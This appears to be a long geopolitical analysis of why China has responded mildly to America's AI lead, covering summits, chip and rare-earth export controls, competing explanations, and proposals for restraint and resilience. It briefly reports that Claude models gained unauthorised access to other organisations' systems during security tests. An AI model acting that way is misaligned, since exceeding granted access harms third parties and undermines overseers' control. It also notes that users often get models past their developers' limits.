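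Qing Yuan treats the American position mainly as unfair. The essay cites World Bank figures showing that a few rich countries have 87% of large models and 91% of the industry's venture capital. It blames "individual countries" for successive export controls, which it says have damaged trust and stalled cooperation on military AI. The proposed remedies, which *Qiushi*'s website published separately on 27 November, include keeping AI under human control and starting international cooperation with less sensitive matters, such as weather warnings and disaster relief.

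Qing Yuan describes runaway AI as a danger to everyone, but does not describe an American superintelligence as a threat to China's survival, which is the fear behind MAIM. Chinese leaders might have that fear without publishing it in a party journal, since doing so would also reveal how far behind they thought they were.

### Summits and the AI dialogue

The two governments first held official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, but the Trump administration did not schedule a second round after it took office. According to Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026), Trump said after visiting Beijing on 13–15 May 2026 that he and Xi had talked about possibly working together on AI "guardrails", and on 19 May China's Foreign Ministry confirmed that they had agreed to launch a government dialogue. Neither side published an agenda.

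Bessent wanted a protocol to stop "non-state actors", such as terrorists and criminals, from getting hold of powerful models. That gave the two governments a common enemy and let them avoid discussing what either might do to the other. He also said China was interested in guardrails because the United States was ahead. This supports Anthropic's view that a lead helps negotiations, although Bessent had an obvious interest in giving that explanation.

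The first session of the new dialogue took place in September, just before Xi travelled to Washington. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) described the accompanying trade consultations as candid and constructive. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) noted that Trump was publicly rejecting guardrails at the time.

Xi's visit to the White House produced the most concrete result so far, an agreement to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that the governments also promised another exchange on AI in November and faster work on military crisis communications. Holland and Brunnstrom (2026), in *Trump, Xi end summit with tea, tour of US archives*, counted AI among the major differences that the summit left unresolved. *Trump hails ‘very productive’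 talks with China’s Xi* (2026) reported that both leaders had also rejected calls from the American technology industry to slow down. Beijing and the White House were therefore closer to each other than to Amodei on whether to slow down.

Before Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release (*US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). Afterwards, he instead said the leaders had agreed that a human should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not launch major military operations by itself (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)).

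The Chinese account is vaguer. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi asked for closer coordination on AI's security risks and said that AI must always remain under human control, but it doesn't mention military operations. Without a joint text, outsiders can't tell whether China agreed to more than it wanted to publicise or Bessent turned a general remark into a specific commitment.

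The incident channel also remains mostly a promise. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that two days before the Shenzhen meeting, neither government had publicly explained who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

According to Xinhua, the leaders also agreed to draw up an action plan for a "constructive China-U.S. relationship of strategic stability". The Chinese writers whom Acton cited in 2013 thought the two countries were too unequal for the term "strategic stability", and Xi may now think otherwise. But he defines the new relationship by respect, fairness and reciprocity, which is closer to general harmony than to what nuclear strategists mean by the term.

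China has been more ambitious with the rest of the world. In July the World AI Cooperation Organization opened in Shanghai, and Xi promised developing countries 5,000 places on AI training courses over five years, according to Xinhua. Wong and Fedasiuk (2026), in *China's AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership*, trace similar initiatives to 2023 and warn that the spread of Chinese rules and standards would raise costs for American companies and help Chinese ones sell abroad. They also concede that China's engagement may have been more performance than substance.

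### Chips and laws at home

China may have given up more through its reluctance to buy American chips than through any other response. Washington cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy up to 75,000 of Nvidia's H200 chips each, or about 750,000 in total. Together these chips would provide nearly a thousand times the compute that counts as significant under the November rule on foreign data centres. By late May Nvidia had delivered none of them, and in November Bessent was still describing "a paucity of orders".

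Washington's terms are part of the explanation. The US government wanted a share of the revenue and required the chips to pass through the United States for testing, which, according to Fudan University, made Chinese officials worry about tampering and hidden backdoors. They had raised similar concerns in July 2025, when China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to answer questions about alleged backdoors in the H20, a weaker chip designed for the Chinese market. Trump's explanation was that the Chinese "want to develop their own" chips.

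Chinese-made chips made up more than 41% of the AI accelerators shipped in China in 2025. DeepSeek has adapted its V4 models to run on Huawei's Ascend chips, and the chipmaker SMIC is expanding its production of advanced chips. Bessent thinks the Chinese chip industry is still "many years behind". If he is right, Beijing is accepting slower AI development now to avoid depending on a supplier that could cut it off.

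China adopted this policy because of AI, but the policy's aim is to make China less vulnerable to American pressure. China's share of Nvidia's revenue has reportedly fallen from more than 20% to about 5%, though American controls caused part of that fall. Neither government seems to regard Nvidia's lost sales as a punishment for American AI research.

Beijing is also tightening regulation. On 3 November China's economic planning agency said it would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards covering the whole life of an AI system, according to the Chinese news site ifeng. Such rules might slow Chinese developers a little, but they put no pressure on American ones.

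Meanwhile, Chinese companies are pursuing recursive self-improvement, the development that strategists fear most. In a post, jacquesthibs reports that Z.ai wants its next model to be "fully self-training" and that Tencent's chief AI scientist has called recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea". jacquesthibs has the impression that these companies have come to believe in AGI but not yet in superintelligence.

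### Rare earths and the new export controls

Rare earths are metals used in magnets, weapons and chipmaking equipment, and China refines most of the world's supply. In April 2025 it began requiring export licences for seven of them in response to Trump's tariffs. It greatly expanded these controls on 9 October 2025, when the commerce ministry said it would decide case by case whether to allow exports for making advanced chips or developing AI with potential military uses.

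The October rules are the Chinese measure that comes closest to coercion over AI, because the ministry named AI in them. But the timing suggests that AI was not the main reason for the rules. Ten days earlier, Washington had extended its export restrictions to the subsidiaries of blacklisted companies, and the two countries were in a trade war. They then agreed a truce, under which China suspended the October rules and the United States suspended its rule on subsidiaries. Beijing had used its strongest economic leverage to bargain over trade and export controls, and had not asked American companies to stop developing anything.

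The threat remains. In September 2026 the two governments extended the truce by only two months. American officials complained that deliveries of rare earths were falling short, according to *Five key takeaways from Trump's summit with Xi Jinping in Washington* (2026). The shortfall could be undeclared pressure or slow paperwork, and Beijing benefits if Washington cannot tell which.

On 16 October 2026 China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* reported that the draft covers the deployment of restricted models abroad but not foreign customers' use of Chinese models through websites and apps. Technology that is already public is exempt, and open-source releases would get simpler licensing. The commerce ministry said that most AI technology would remain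 freely exportable and that one aim was to prevent misuse. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, reported that exporters of the listed technologies must register in advance until the final list takes effect.

These controls would do little harm to American developers, who are ahead in most areas and could still download the public Chinese models. They look more like an attempt to keep Chinese advances from leaking out. Beijing condemns such controls when Washington uses them, and its own turn to them suggests that officials think Chinese AI is now worth protecting.

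November 2026 was a better test of how Beijing would react. Washington announced its restrictions on rented computing power in the same week that Trump met Xi in Shenzhen. The summit went ahead. In October 2025 China had retaliated against a new American export rule within ten days, but by early December 2026 it was not publicly known to have taken any comparable step. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) cites analysts who expect the new chip restrictions and an unfinished tariff deal to strain relations. Beijing may be saving its response for the negotiations in Miami.

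### Covert collection and military signals

American officials accuse China of taking AI technology. Shortly before the May summit, a White House memorandum alleged "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns", mostly based in China, to distil American models. Distillation and chip smuggling are obviously motivated by AI, but their purpose is to catch up. Bessent has also said that people are using "dangerous" Chinese models in cyberattacks, but this claim is about what the models can do and does not show that Beijing ordered an attack on an American AI company.

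The leaders have not let such accusations disrupt their meetings. Bessent said that Trump and Xi did not discuss spying allegations involving Nvidia's former chief executive, Jensen Huang, and a Chinese national when they met in Shenzhen.

There is even less evidence of a military response. China's nuclear build-up began before the current AI race, and Xi's warnings about Taiwan concern the island's political status. In Shenzhen he told Trump that the United States should "keep doing the right thing" on Taiwan, which is milder than his warning in May. The military steps explicitly linked to AI, or taken alongside agreements about it, are meant to reduce danger. They include the work on crisis communications and, if Bessent's account is accurate, the understanding about human involvement in military decisions.

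### Whether the response is muted

China's publicly known response can fairly be called muted if we count only harmful acts aimed at American frontier AI. The rare-earth rules of October 2025 come closest to such an act, and China suspended them within weeks.

China's effort as a whole shows that its government cares about its position in AI. It is passing up hundreds of thousands of advanced chips to build its own industry. Chinese companies are also giving away models that American companies would like to charge for. According to Zhou, the leading ones cost far less to use than comparable closed American models, sometimes less than a tenth as much. If Chinese chips and models became the standard in much of the world, the United States might lose more than it would from an act of sabotage that delayed one training run by six months. Khrushchev's build-up before the Cuban missile crisis is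 also a reason to take slow responses seriously.

It is hard to say how much of this is a response to the American lead. In 2017, five years before ChatGPT, China announced its plan to become the world leader in AI by 2030, and it would want its own chip industry even if American and Chinese models were equally good. Releasing model weights also makes commercial sense for companies trying to win customers from better-known rivals. The reluctance to buy H200s is stronger evidence, because China is giving up compute it could have had, but even that is a reaction more to Washington's control over the supply than to what OpenAI or Anthropic has built. China has responded strongly to the export controls but, as far as anyone can show, rather weakly to the lead itself.

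Public evidence is least reliable about covert action. If each Chinese covert operation against American AI projects had a one-in-ten chance of becoming public within a year, there would be a 59% chance that five operations all remained secret for that year, and a 12% chance that 20 did. The one-in-ten rate is a guess, and the discovery of one operation might expose others, but the lack of public reports so far is stronger evidence against a large campaign than against a few careful attempts.

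In September Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. A company that found signs of an intrusion would now also have to rule out its own AI, or a competitor's, before blaming a foreign government.

Beijing may also have warned Washington in private. A private threat can still deter, and the new dialogue gives Chinese officials regular opportunities to make one.

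## Why the response has not been sharper

At a CNAS event in spring 2025, Harry Krejsa of Carnegie Mellon University asked why the American lead had not already done more to destabilise relations with China. Krejsa said that in Xi's place he would find it "nearly intolerable". Rinehart (2025) reports in *China's AI Strategy* that the panel left the question largely unanswered.

Analysts have proposed at least seven explanations. Beijing may want to spread AI through its economy rather than win a race to AGI. It may expect to catch up, or trust its nuclear weapons to protect it even if it does not. It may think that an attack would hurt China too much and achieve too little, or that copying and open-weight models meet its needs well enough. It may not be able to tell when the United States has crossed a dangerous threshold. Or it may be alarmed and keeping quiet. Several could be true at once,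 and the lack of an attack does not show which are right because it is consistent with all seven.

The lack of milder responses is more informative than the lack of a military one. Fear of American retaliation can explain why China has not bombed a data centre, but it is a poor explanation of why China has not used rare earths to demand limits on American AI, because China did use them against American export controls in October 2025 and got a truce. Beijing had a tool that worked, with consequences it could bear, and chose not to use it for this purpose. This suggests that Beijing doesn't yet want to stop American AI badly enough to use it.

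### What Chinese leaders want from AI

The usual explanation is that Beijing regards AI as a general-purpose technology, like electricity. The policy journal American Affairs calls this perhaps the most influential view in China. A government that holds it will care how many factories and hospitals use AI, and will not mind much if an American company reaches AGI a few months before a Chinese one.

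Kyle Chan (2026) of the Brookings Institution told a congressional committee in April that Chinese policymakers were not aiming for AGI. They wanted AI in manufacturing, healthcare, research and government services. In Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI 'race'?* (2026), a podcast recorded in June, he called China "AI-pilled but not AGI-pilled", internet slang for being convinced by AI but not by AGI. Companies' spending plans fit this. Alibaba intends to invest a little over $53 billion in AI over three years, or about $18 billion a year. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft together planned to spend $650 billion in 2026, about nine times as much per company. But Chan attributes the difference partly to a shortage of chips and capital, so it doesn't show what Chinese companies would do if they had the choice.

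Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge University and the researcher Kristy Loke made the same case in *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence* (The Wire China, 2025). They reported that most of China's influential policy advisers were unconvinced that AGI was imminent and thought current methods would probably not be enough to reach it. They also saw no sign of a Chinese Manhattan Project for AGI. In their view, the race to AGI is between American companies, which use fear of a Chinese AGI to argue against regulation.

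Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* adds evidence from official plans. The AI+ Initiative, the most detailed statement of China's national strategy, does not mention AGI or superintelligence. The five-year plan released in March 2026 promises only to "explore development paths" for AGI. Ó hÉigeartaigh co-wrote the research behind this article, so the article is not independent support for his earlier essay.

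The government's handling of compute is better evidence of its views than the wording of its plans. If Beijing thought that AGI would decide the balance of power, it could pool the country's scarce chips in one project, which might then roughly match a leading American company. Transformer found no concerted move to do so. Beijing has also discouraged purchases of Nvidia's H200 chips to help its own chipmakers, which would be a strange choice if it expected the contest to be over in two or three years. The only Chinese programme that Chan compares to the Manhattan Project is the effort to make chips at home.

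The main dissent is *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy*, published by the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research institute. It argues that the Chinese government treats AGI and the spread of ordinary AI as two parts of one strategy. The central government and the city of Beijing backed a dedicated AGI institute in 2020. In 2023 the city adopted measures to pool compute and look for new routes to AGI, and Anhui province and Shanghai have their own AGI programmes. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, also finds that China has not de-emphasised its state-sponsored pursuit of AGI, and that it is investing in several routes, including AI modelled on the brain and AI that learns through robots.

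The two camps often cite the same documents. In April 2025 Xi told the Politburo, the party's top leadership body, that China should "seize the decisive opportunity and win the advantage" in AI, which the Jamestown Foundation takes as tacit support for AGI. Rinehart cites the same meeting but quotes the state broadcaster's headline, which called for an "application-oriented" approach. Translation adds to the confusion because the Chinese term for AGI can also mean "general-purpose artificial intelligence". A provincial AGI programme may therefore be funding fairly ordinary models.

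In the CNAS study of AGI and the two superpowers, Stokes considers four interpretations of China's interest in AGI and finds that none is sufficient on its own, describing it instead as a "messy and still-developing mix" of all four. AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing, but it is not the "North Star" that it is in Silicon Valley and might never become one. This seems the fairest summary of the documents. The Jamestown Foundation shows that Chinese governments fund AGI research, but a government can do that without believing that whoever gets AGI first will dominate everyone else.

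Chinese scientists also tend to imagine AGI differently. In ChinaTalk's *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement*, Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab describes researchers who think language alone cannot produce AGI, and that AI will also need images, sound and experience of how the physical world responds to its actions. AGI of that kind would probably arrive slowly and would favour a country with many robots and factories. Someone who expects it has little reason to panic about an American lead in language models. Qian warns that each country imagines AGI in terms of what it already has, so neither may recognise what the other is building.

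### Whether that view has changed since mid-2026

In September 2026 the journalist Derek Thompson (2026) consulted a dozen specialists for *How China Thinks About AI* and found them less certain that China was uninterested in AGI. A leaked transcript of a May investor meeting had shown that DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, was devoted to building AGI. Chinese researchers were publishing more papers on "L5" AI, which would direct its own improvement without people. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute for International Economics told Thompson that Chinese companies take AGI and recursive self-improvement more seriously than most people believe, though he called himself an outlier. He said the companies see themselves as fast followers that can rely on American work on safety and security.

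Companies' ambitions do not necessarily become policy. A sceptic in ChinaTalk's 2025 debate *An anon asks the question* pointed out that Liang had met Premier Li Qiang, supposedly to discuss that year's government work report. The report later promised wider use of large models and "AI-enabled phones and computers".

Officials have since become more concerned. Thorbecke (2026) reports in *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* that a new government safety framework warns of a self-accelerating trend in AI. The Straits Times reports that Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published an essay on AI on 13 September. The *Qiushi* essay on runaway AI followed in November, although jacquesthibs cautions that some readers may take it as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy.

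These warnings are mostly about people losing control of AI or misusing it, not about Washington keeping control of a superintelligence and using it to dominate China. Beijing has asked for joint safety rules, which can satisfy someone who mainly fears a loss of control, but not someone who fears domination.

The evidence on domination has changed less. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment told Thompson that AI is now by far the technology Chinese leaders care about most, but that Xi still sees it as a way to improve many industries. He said that Americans ask whether each advance means AGI is close, but that China's political leaders have not been drawn in the same way to the conclusion that it is.

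The first explanation is therefore weaker than it was in 2025. It no longer fits the leading Chinese companies well and may soon not fit the government either. It still explains Beijing's unwillingness to use its rare-earth leverage on AI better than the alternatives do. Large purchases of H200s or an order giving one laboratory first claim on the country's chips would be evidence against it.

If the explanation is right, a change of mind in Beijing could cause a crisis, while a wider lead by itself would not. Dean Ball, who helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, told 80,000 Hours in September 2025 that he was thankful China did not seem very interested in AGI. He worried about what would happen if its leaders came to take AGI seriously late and found themselves far behind. By then they would have lost years in which they could have pooled compute or bought more chips, and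 would have fewer peaceful ways to catch up, which may make their alarm worse.

### The expectation of catching up

Beijing might take AGI seriously and still wait if it expected to build its own soon after the United States did. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* argues that competitors will be able to replicate AGI, and notes that the American nuclear monopoly lasted only four years. It reports that estimates of the gap in frontier models have fallen from 12–14 months to two or three. In *China, the United States, and the AI Race*, Michael Froman, president of the Council on Foreign Relations, asked what could happen in a six-month gap that would put the winner in a categorically different position.

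The worked example of the declining state shows how much it matters whether the state expects its decline to last. With its losses from war set at 1, the state attacked when it expected its chance of winning to fall permanently by 20 points. The table shows the value of peace if the state instead expects to recover its old strength.

| How long the weakness lasts | Fighting now | Best available peace | Result |
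|---|---|---|---|
| One year | 3 | 3.43 | Peace |
| Two years | 3 | 3.19 | Peace |
| Three years | 3 | 2.97 | Attack |
| Permanently | 3 | 1.9 | Attack |

The state accepts up to two years of weakness, even if its rival concedes nothing in that time, because it will soon regain its bargaining power. The figures are illustrative, but a government that trusts its ability to recover can tolerate a large temporary loss of power.

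China's progress with chips gives it some grounds for confidence. Chan told Congress that Chinese factories aimed to raise production of advanced chips from 20,000 wafers a year to 100,000 within one or two years, and that Huawei expected to make 750,000 of its latest Ascend processors in 2026. He thinks export controls can slow Chinese AI in the near term but are unlikely to halt it. But individual Chinese chips will probably stay well behind Nvidia's.

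The nuclear comparison is less reassuring than it looks. Once the Soviet Union could destroy American cities, further improvements to the American arsenal mattered less. The Asia Society says that AI has no finish line. If that is right, a follower could match every American advance and still be behind, because the United States would have moved further ahead by then. A steady gap of a few months would be tolerable, but not one that kept growing because AI was speeding up AI research.

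Of the seven explanations, this one most directly predicts trouble from a wider lead. Beijing would remain calm through a bad year but become alarmed when its officials stopped believing the gap would close. One sign of that loss of belief would be a change in the Chinese press, which now reports that the gap is narrowing, although censors could delay that change for a long time.

### Cheaper ways to compete

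As long as Chinese companies can distil American models, rent foreign chips and hire people who know American methods, they get much of the value of American AI research at a fraction of its cost. Sabotaging American AI would damage the source they are copying. Chan cautions that distillation improves models only to a limited extent and does not explain all of China's progress, so an end to copying would hurt Chinese companies but would not stop their progress.

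Open-weight models give China another way to gain influence. The Chinese scholar Di, in *China's AI Strategy*, expects the competition to be decided in third countries and wants China to win them over with open-source technology and low prices. There is some evidence that this works. Chinese models have overtaken American ones in total downloads on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. R. David Edelman, a former White House official, said on the Brookings podcast with Chan that companies had told him privately they would use Chinese models despite their discomfort, because these cost 5% as much as American ones. Mazarr reports that Chinese experts see long-term advantages in open models even though these models are less powerful.

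None of this would protect China from a superintelligence that it could not copy. The November rule on rented compute also closes one of these routes, and nobody can distil a model that an American company keeps to itself. China's policy of giving models away may not last either. Fedasiuk (2026), in *The Looming Closure of China's AI Frontier*, thinks the most powerful ones are unlikely to remain freely downloadable.

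If Beijing has been patient because it has easier alternatives to confrontation, closing them off should lead it to escalate gradually. It would probably turn first to more smuggling and theft, then to economic coercion. The day after China expanded its rare-earth controls in October 2025, Froman wrote that the new rules covered any product with as little as 0.1% Chinese heavy rare earths. He could not tell whether Beijing wanted to hold back American AI, gain something to trade away, or build leverage over unrelated matters such as Taiwan. If Beijing demanded limits on American AI research in exchange for mineral supplies, that would settle the question and give Washington some warning before anything worse.

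Beijing may have been patient because Chinese companies can copy American AI. The cancellation of Moonshot's deal for Nvidia chips in Indonesia makes this explanation testable now. If Chinese companies fall further behind over the next year and Beijing still only complains, copying was probably not the main reason for its patience.

### Nuclear confidence and the price of an attack

A government that trusts its nuclear forces can let a rival get ahead in AI without fearing conquest. Sheehan doubts that superintelligence would bring a "decisive strategic advantage" and said nuclear specialists find the idea very hard to accept. China's growing arsenal should make its leaders even more confident.

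Some Chinese military writers doubt that China's nuclear deterrent is secure. The Jamestown Foundation cites an article in *PLA Daily*, the armed forces' newspaper, which warned that drone swarms could get through air defences and strike China's nuclear forces first, a result it called "unilaterally assured destruction". Another Chinese analyst wrote in 2019 that better American tracking and precision weapons were weakening mutual vulnerability. Military writers everywhere have reason to describe threats that call for larger budgets, so these warnings are limited evidence of what Xi thinks, but they do show that Chinese readers have long known the argument that AI could undermine their deterrent.

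Nuclear weapons also do little to prevent lesser losses, such as a weaker position in the South China Sea or dependence on American software. Confidence in them explains why Beijing does not feel desperate, but not why it has done so little to protect these interests.

If Beijing lost this confidence, it would probably respond first by putting its nuclear forces on higher alert, which would address the problem more directly than attacking a data centre. American success in tracking China's mobile launchers might cause that loss of confidence, especially if officials boasted about it, but a wider lead in general-purpose AI would not be enough.

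The risk and difficulty of an attack restrain Beijing even if it is frightened. Mazarr calls attacks on a rival's AI "so impractical and profoundly risky" that leaders are unlikely to choose them. This is the best explanation for the lack of open force, because it holds whatever Chinese leaders believe about AGI. It does not explain the lack of economic pressure, and it is much less convincing for covert cyberattacks.

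This restraint may also weaken as AI improves. Chinese models are getting better at hacking, some months behind American ones, so a saboteur may soon be able to do more damage with less risk of being caught. American defenders will have better tools too, but covert sabotage could still become less risky for China even if the American lead stayed the same. A war over Taiwan would also weaken the restraint, since China would already be suffering most of the harm that comes from fighting the United States.

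### A threshold that nobody can see

Edelman said on the Brookings podcast, "We're not gonna get some big memo once we reach AGI", and thought one could argue that a form of AGI already existed. If Beijing would act only when the United States was about to reach a particular threshold, it might never recognise when to act.

Mazarr observed in February 2026 that neither government was behaving as if strategic defeat were near. He added that this could change if "a single, profound threshold" forced one of them to face the possibility of defeat. He doubts this will happen, because he expects leaders on both sides to notice that AI progress is gradual and uneven.

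Historical cases are less reassuring than Mazarr's account. The steady growth of Russian power was enough to frighten German leaders in 1914, even without a clear threshold. A public event can also make people perceive a threshold when the technology has none. The Soviet satellite Sputnik alarmed Americans in 1957 although the United States was still well ahead in nuclear weapons.

Anthropic's announcement of Mythos was a modest test of whether a visible jump in AI capability leads to a crisis, and within weeks Beijing had agreed to talks. So such a jump does not always lead to a crisis, at least when the capability is hacking and China expects to have it within months. An announcement that a company had fully automated its research would be a harder test, because it would suggest that the American lead was not only large but about to grow.

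### Alarm behind closed doors

Chinese leaders may already be more frightened than they admit. Saying so would show Washington how much its lead is worth and might encourage it to press harder. It would also contradict years of confident reporting at home.

In a KPMG survey of 47 countries, 69% of Chinese respondents said that the benefits of AI outweighed its risks, compared with 35% of Americans. But in *The Missing Resistance in China's AI Debate*, the human rights researcher Yaqiu Wang (2026) warned against reading too much into the lack of open opposition to AI in China, and attributed it to "control, not consent". Censors have removed articles asking whether China was becoming an "AI island" cut off from foreign tools. The authorities barred executives of the AI company Manus from leaving the country while investigating its sale to Meta, and later blocked the deal. Company founders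 have learned to leave the large questions about AI to the state.

Wang writes about citizens and companies, and her evidence does not show that Xi is privately afraid. It does mean that outsiders cannot learn what Chinese officials fear from sources such as leaks, lawsuits and public quarrels, as they can with American officials. Censorship could be hiding fear, but it could equally be hiding a consensus among officials that Silicon Valley's talk of superintelligence is nonsense.

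Beijing's silence is weak evidence that it fears an imminent loss of power to American AI, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose an observer initially puts the chance of such fear at 30%. If an alarmed government would certainly keep quiet, and a calm one would do so 80% of the time, the silence raises the estimate only to 35%. Choices that involve a sacrifice reveal more than public statements do. If an alarmed government would be 20% likely to hold back purchases of H200s, and a calm one 60% likely, Beijing's decision to hold back lowers the estimate from 35% to 15%. These probabilities are guesses, and Washington's terms for the sale may have put off even a worried buyer.

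Beijing may be alarmed but hiding it. This explanation is hard to disprove because it fits almost any public behaviour. If it is right, there should be some physical traces, such as data centres moved underground, unusual stockpiles or a secret project that uses large numbers of chips. American intelligence agencies may know of some. It would also mean that a widening American lead could cause a crisis with very little public warning, once it passed a limit Beijing had set privately.

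### What each explanation predicts if the lead widens

| Explanation | If the lead widens | What would end the restraint |
|---|---|---|
| AI is a general-purpose technology | Calm | Leaders decide that the first country to reach AGI will dominate |
| China expects to catch up | Crisis, once the gap looks lasting | Officials stop believing that the gap will close |
| Nuclear weapons protect China | Calm, perhaps with more warheads | The United States appears able to find the missiles or stop them |
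| An attack costs too much and achieves too little | Calm | Effective sabotage becomes cheap and hard to trace, or war has already begun |
| Cheaper options work | Rising pressure, then crisis, if the lead widens because copying has stopped | Washington closes the main routes and open models lose their appeal |
| No visible threshold | Calm if the change is gradual, crisis if it is sudden and public | An unmistakable event, such as fully automated AI research |
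| Beijing is alarmed but quiet | Crisis with little warning | The lead passes a limit that only Beijing knows |

The evidence best supports a combination of two explanations. First, Chinese leaders do not seem to believe that trailing by some months will mean a lasting loss of power, partly because they value the spread of AI more than AGI and partly because their companies have kept up so far. This explains why they have not used mild coercion. Second, if they changed their minds, the consequences of an attack would still deter them from open force, but would do less to deter sabotage or economic pressure.

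Having several reasons for restraint makes it more reliable only if they don't all fail together. Suppose that the general-purpose view, nuclear confidence and the drawbacks of an attack each have a 30% chance of failing as reasons over the next decade, and that any one of them is enough to prevent an attack. If they fail independently, the chance that all three fail is under 3%. If the same event would make them all fail, it is 30%. Rapid recursive self-improvement might come close to being such an event. It could persuade Beijing that AGI matters, speed up the American search for Chinese missiles and, once Chinese models had followed, reduce the drawbacks of sabotage. It would also undermine Beijing's expectation of catching up.

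## Restraint, resilience and agreement as ways to make a lead tolerable

China's reasons for holding back could all disappear at the same time, so the United States cannot rely on them. Washington could try to make its lead less alarming by showing that it would not use superior AI to threaten China's survival, by protecting its AI industry so well that an attack would achieve little, or by agreeing with China to develop AI more slowly.

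### Promises of restraint

*Demonstrating Restraint*, by Liam Patell and Oliver Guest, examines how the United States could convince rivals that it would not "trample" them, meaning use an AI advantage to threaten their survival. The aim is to ease the commitment problem. Patell and Guest say restraint would benefit the United States, because a preventive war would do it great harm even if it won.

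They see two main obstacles. A country's behaviour while others can still resist it is weak evidence of how it would behave once they could not. Its intentions may also change, because a new president may want different things, or the same president may become more ambitious as domination becomes possible.

A promise is more believable if it costs something, but the timing of the cost matters.

| Kind of cost | When the state pays | Example |
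|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later, and only if it breaks its word | Loss of reputation after a public promise |
| Sunk cost | Now, whatever it does later | The expense of mobilising troops |
| Instalment cost | Later, whatever it does | The upkeep of a nuclear base abroad |
| Reducible cost | Now, but it can recover some by acting as promised | Assets that a third party holds |

The paper's appendices model this as a game. The leading country sends a signal, and its rival decides whether to attack. If the rival does not attack, the leader gains a decisive advantage and chooses whether to use it. Suppose that war would cost each side 30, and that an aggressive leader would gain 100 by using the advantage against its rival, while a restrained one would gain nothing.

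A sunk cost of 20 does not help the rival tell a restrained leader from an aggressive one. The restrained leader would accept it to avoid a war in which it would lose 30, but the aggressive leader would accept it even more readily, because it expects to gain 100 later. Instalment costs fail for the same reason. Tying hands can work, but only if the penalty for breaking the promise is at least 100. Both kinds of leader would then make the promise and keep it, so the rival would not need to tell them apart.

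Concern for its reputation alone is unlikely to make the United States keep a promise of restraint. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to China if the United States gained from it, and other countries could do little to punish a state that dominated them. Patell and Guest therefore consider material penalties. The United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country it does not control and use them remotely, on the understanding that the host would seize or destroy them if the United States used its lead to dominate a rival. But a penalty large enough to deter an aggressive government would be politically hard for the United States to accept, and a country with overwhelming power might take the chips back by force.

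The most reassuring step would be to make trampling impossible, for instance by building AI that could not or would not help with it. Developers do not know how to do this reliably, since users often get models to do things their developers tried to prevent. China would also have to verify that the models it knew about had these limits and that the United States had no secret models without them. Even a model that refused to design weapons might make scientific discoveries that led to weapons, or help build a successor that did not refuse.

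The paper's more speculative ideas include weapons that can fire only after an enemy attack, and a switch that automatically cuts power to military data centres if the United States strikes first. Both would depend on sensors that each side would have reason to learn to fool. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran is a partial precedent for automatic penalties, because United Nations sanctions would return unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted.

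More ordinary measures include appointing officials with a record of restraint, writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the rules that developers train their models to follow, and giving Congress more control over first strikes. A 2014 bill on war powers defined a significant armed conflict as a combat operation that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week. That definition could miss an AI-enabled first strike, which might involve no soldiers and be over in a day. Some measures could also backfire. New oversight rules for secret AI-derived weapons, for example, might lead Beijing to think that such weapons were on the way.

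Restraint is easier to demonstrate if the rival is already unsure of the danger. To justify an attack, China would have to believe that a decisive advantage was possible, that the United States was going to get one, and that the United States would use it to trample China. If being trampled would be a loss of 100 for China and attacking would be a loss of 30, China should attack only if it thinks the chance that all three are true is above 30%. If it thinks each of the first two is 80% likely, American promises have to bring the third below 47%. If it thinks each of the first two is 50% likely, it should not attack even if it is certain that the United States would use a decisive advantage to trample it. The promises only have to hold until the time when China expects to catch up.

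But a promise not to threaten its survival would still leave China exposed to the lesser losses that Fearon's theory covers, such as having to accept worse terms in the South China Sea. The dispute over Taiwan would also complicate a pledge to respect sovereignty.

### Making an attack achieve less

Resilience reduces the opportunity to attack. Mazarr offers his version, "Resilient Equilibrium", as an alternative to MAIM's threats of sabotage. He wants both governments to formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects. The United States would also improve its intelligence on foreign AI and on accidents and misuse, and keep investing to avoid falling decisively behind. Most importantly, it would hide, disperse, defend and duplicate parts of its AI industry, while the rest of the country prepared for attacks on infrastructure and for operating with damaged systems.

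Mazarr expects superintelligence to bring a long series of separate dangers, such as a terrorist's attempt to make a new pathogen. Better cybersecurity and disaster recovery would help against these dangers whether or not China was involved.

The AGI Rideout strategy, which Frelinger and Mueller proposed in April 2026, focuses more on military competition. They want the United States to develop countermeasures to an adversary's AI-enabled weapons and make its AI industry more resilient. They think much of the danger comes from the expectation that whoever reaches AGI first will gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage. Their strategy aims to avoid disaster whatever course the race takes and to leave American leaders with as many options as possible, rather than to win the race or slow it.

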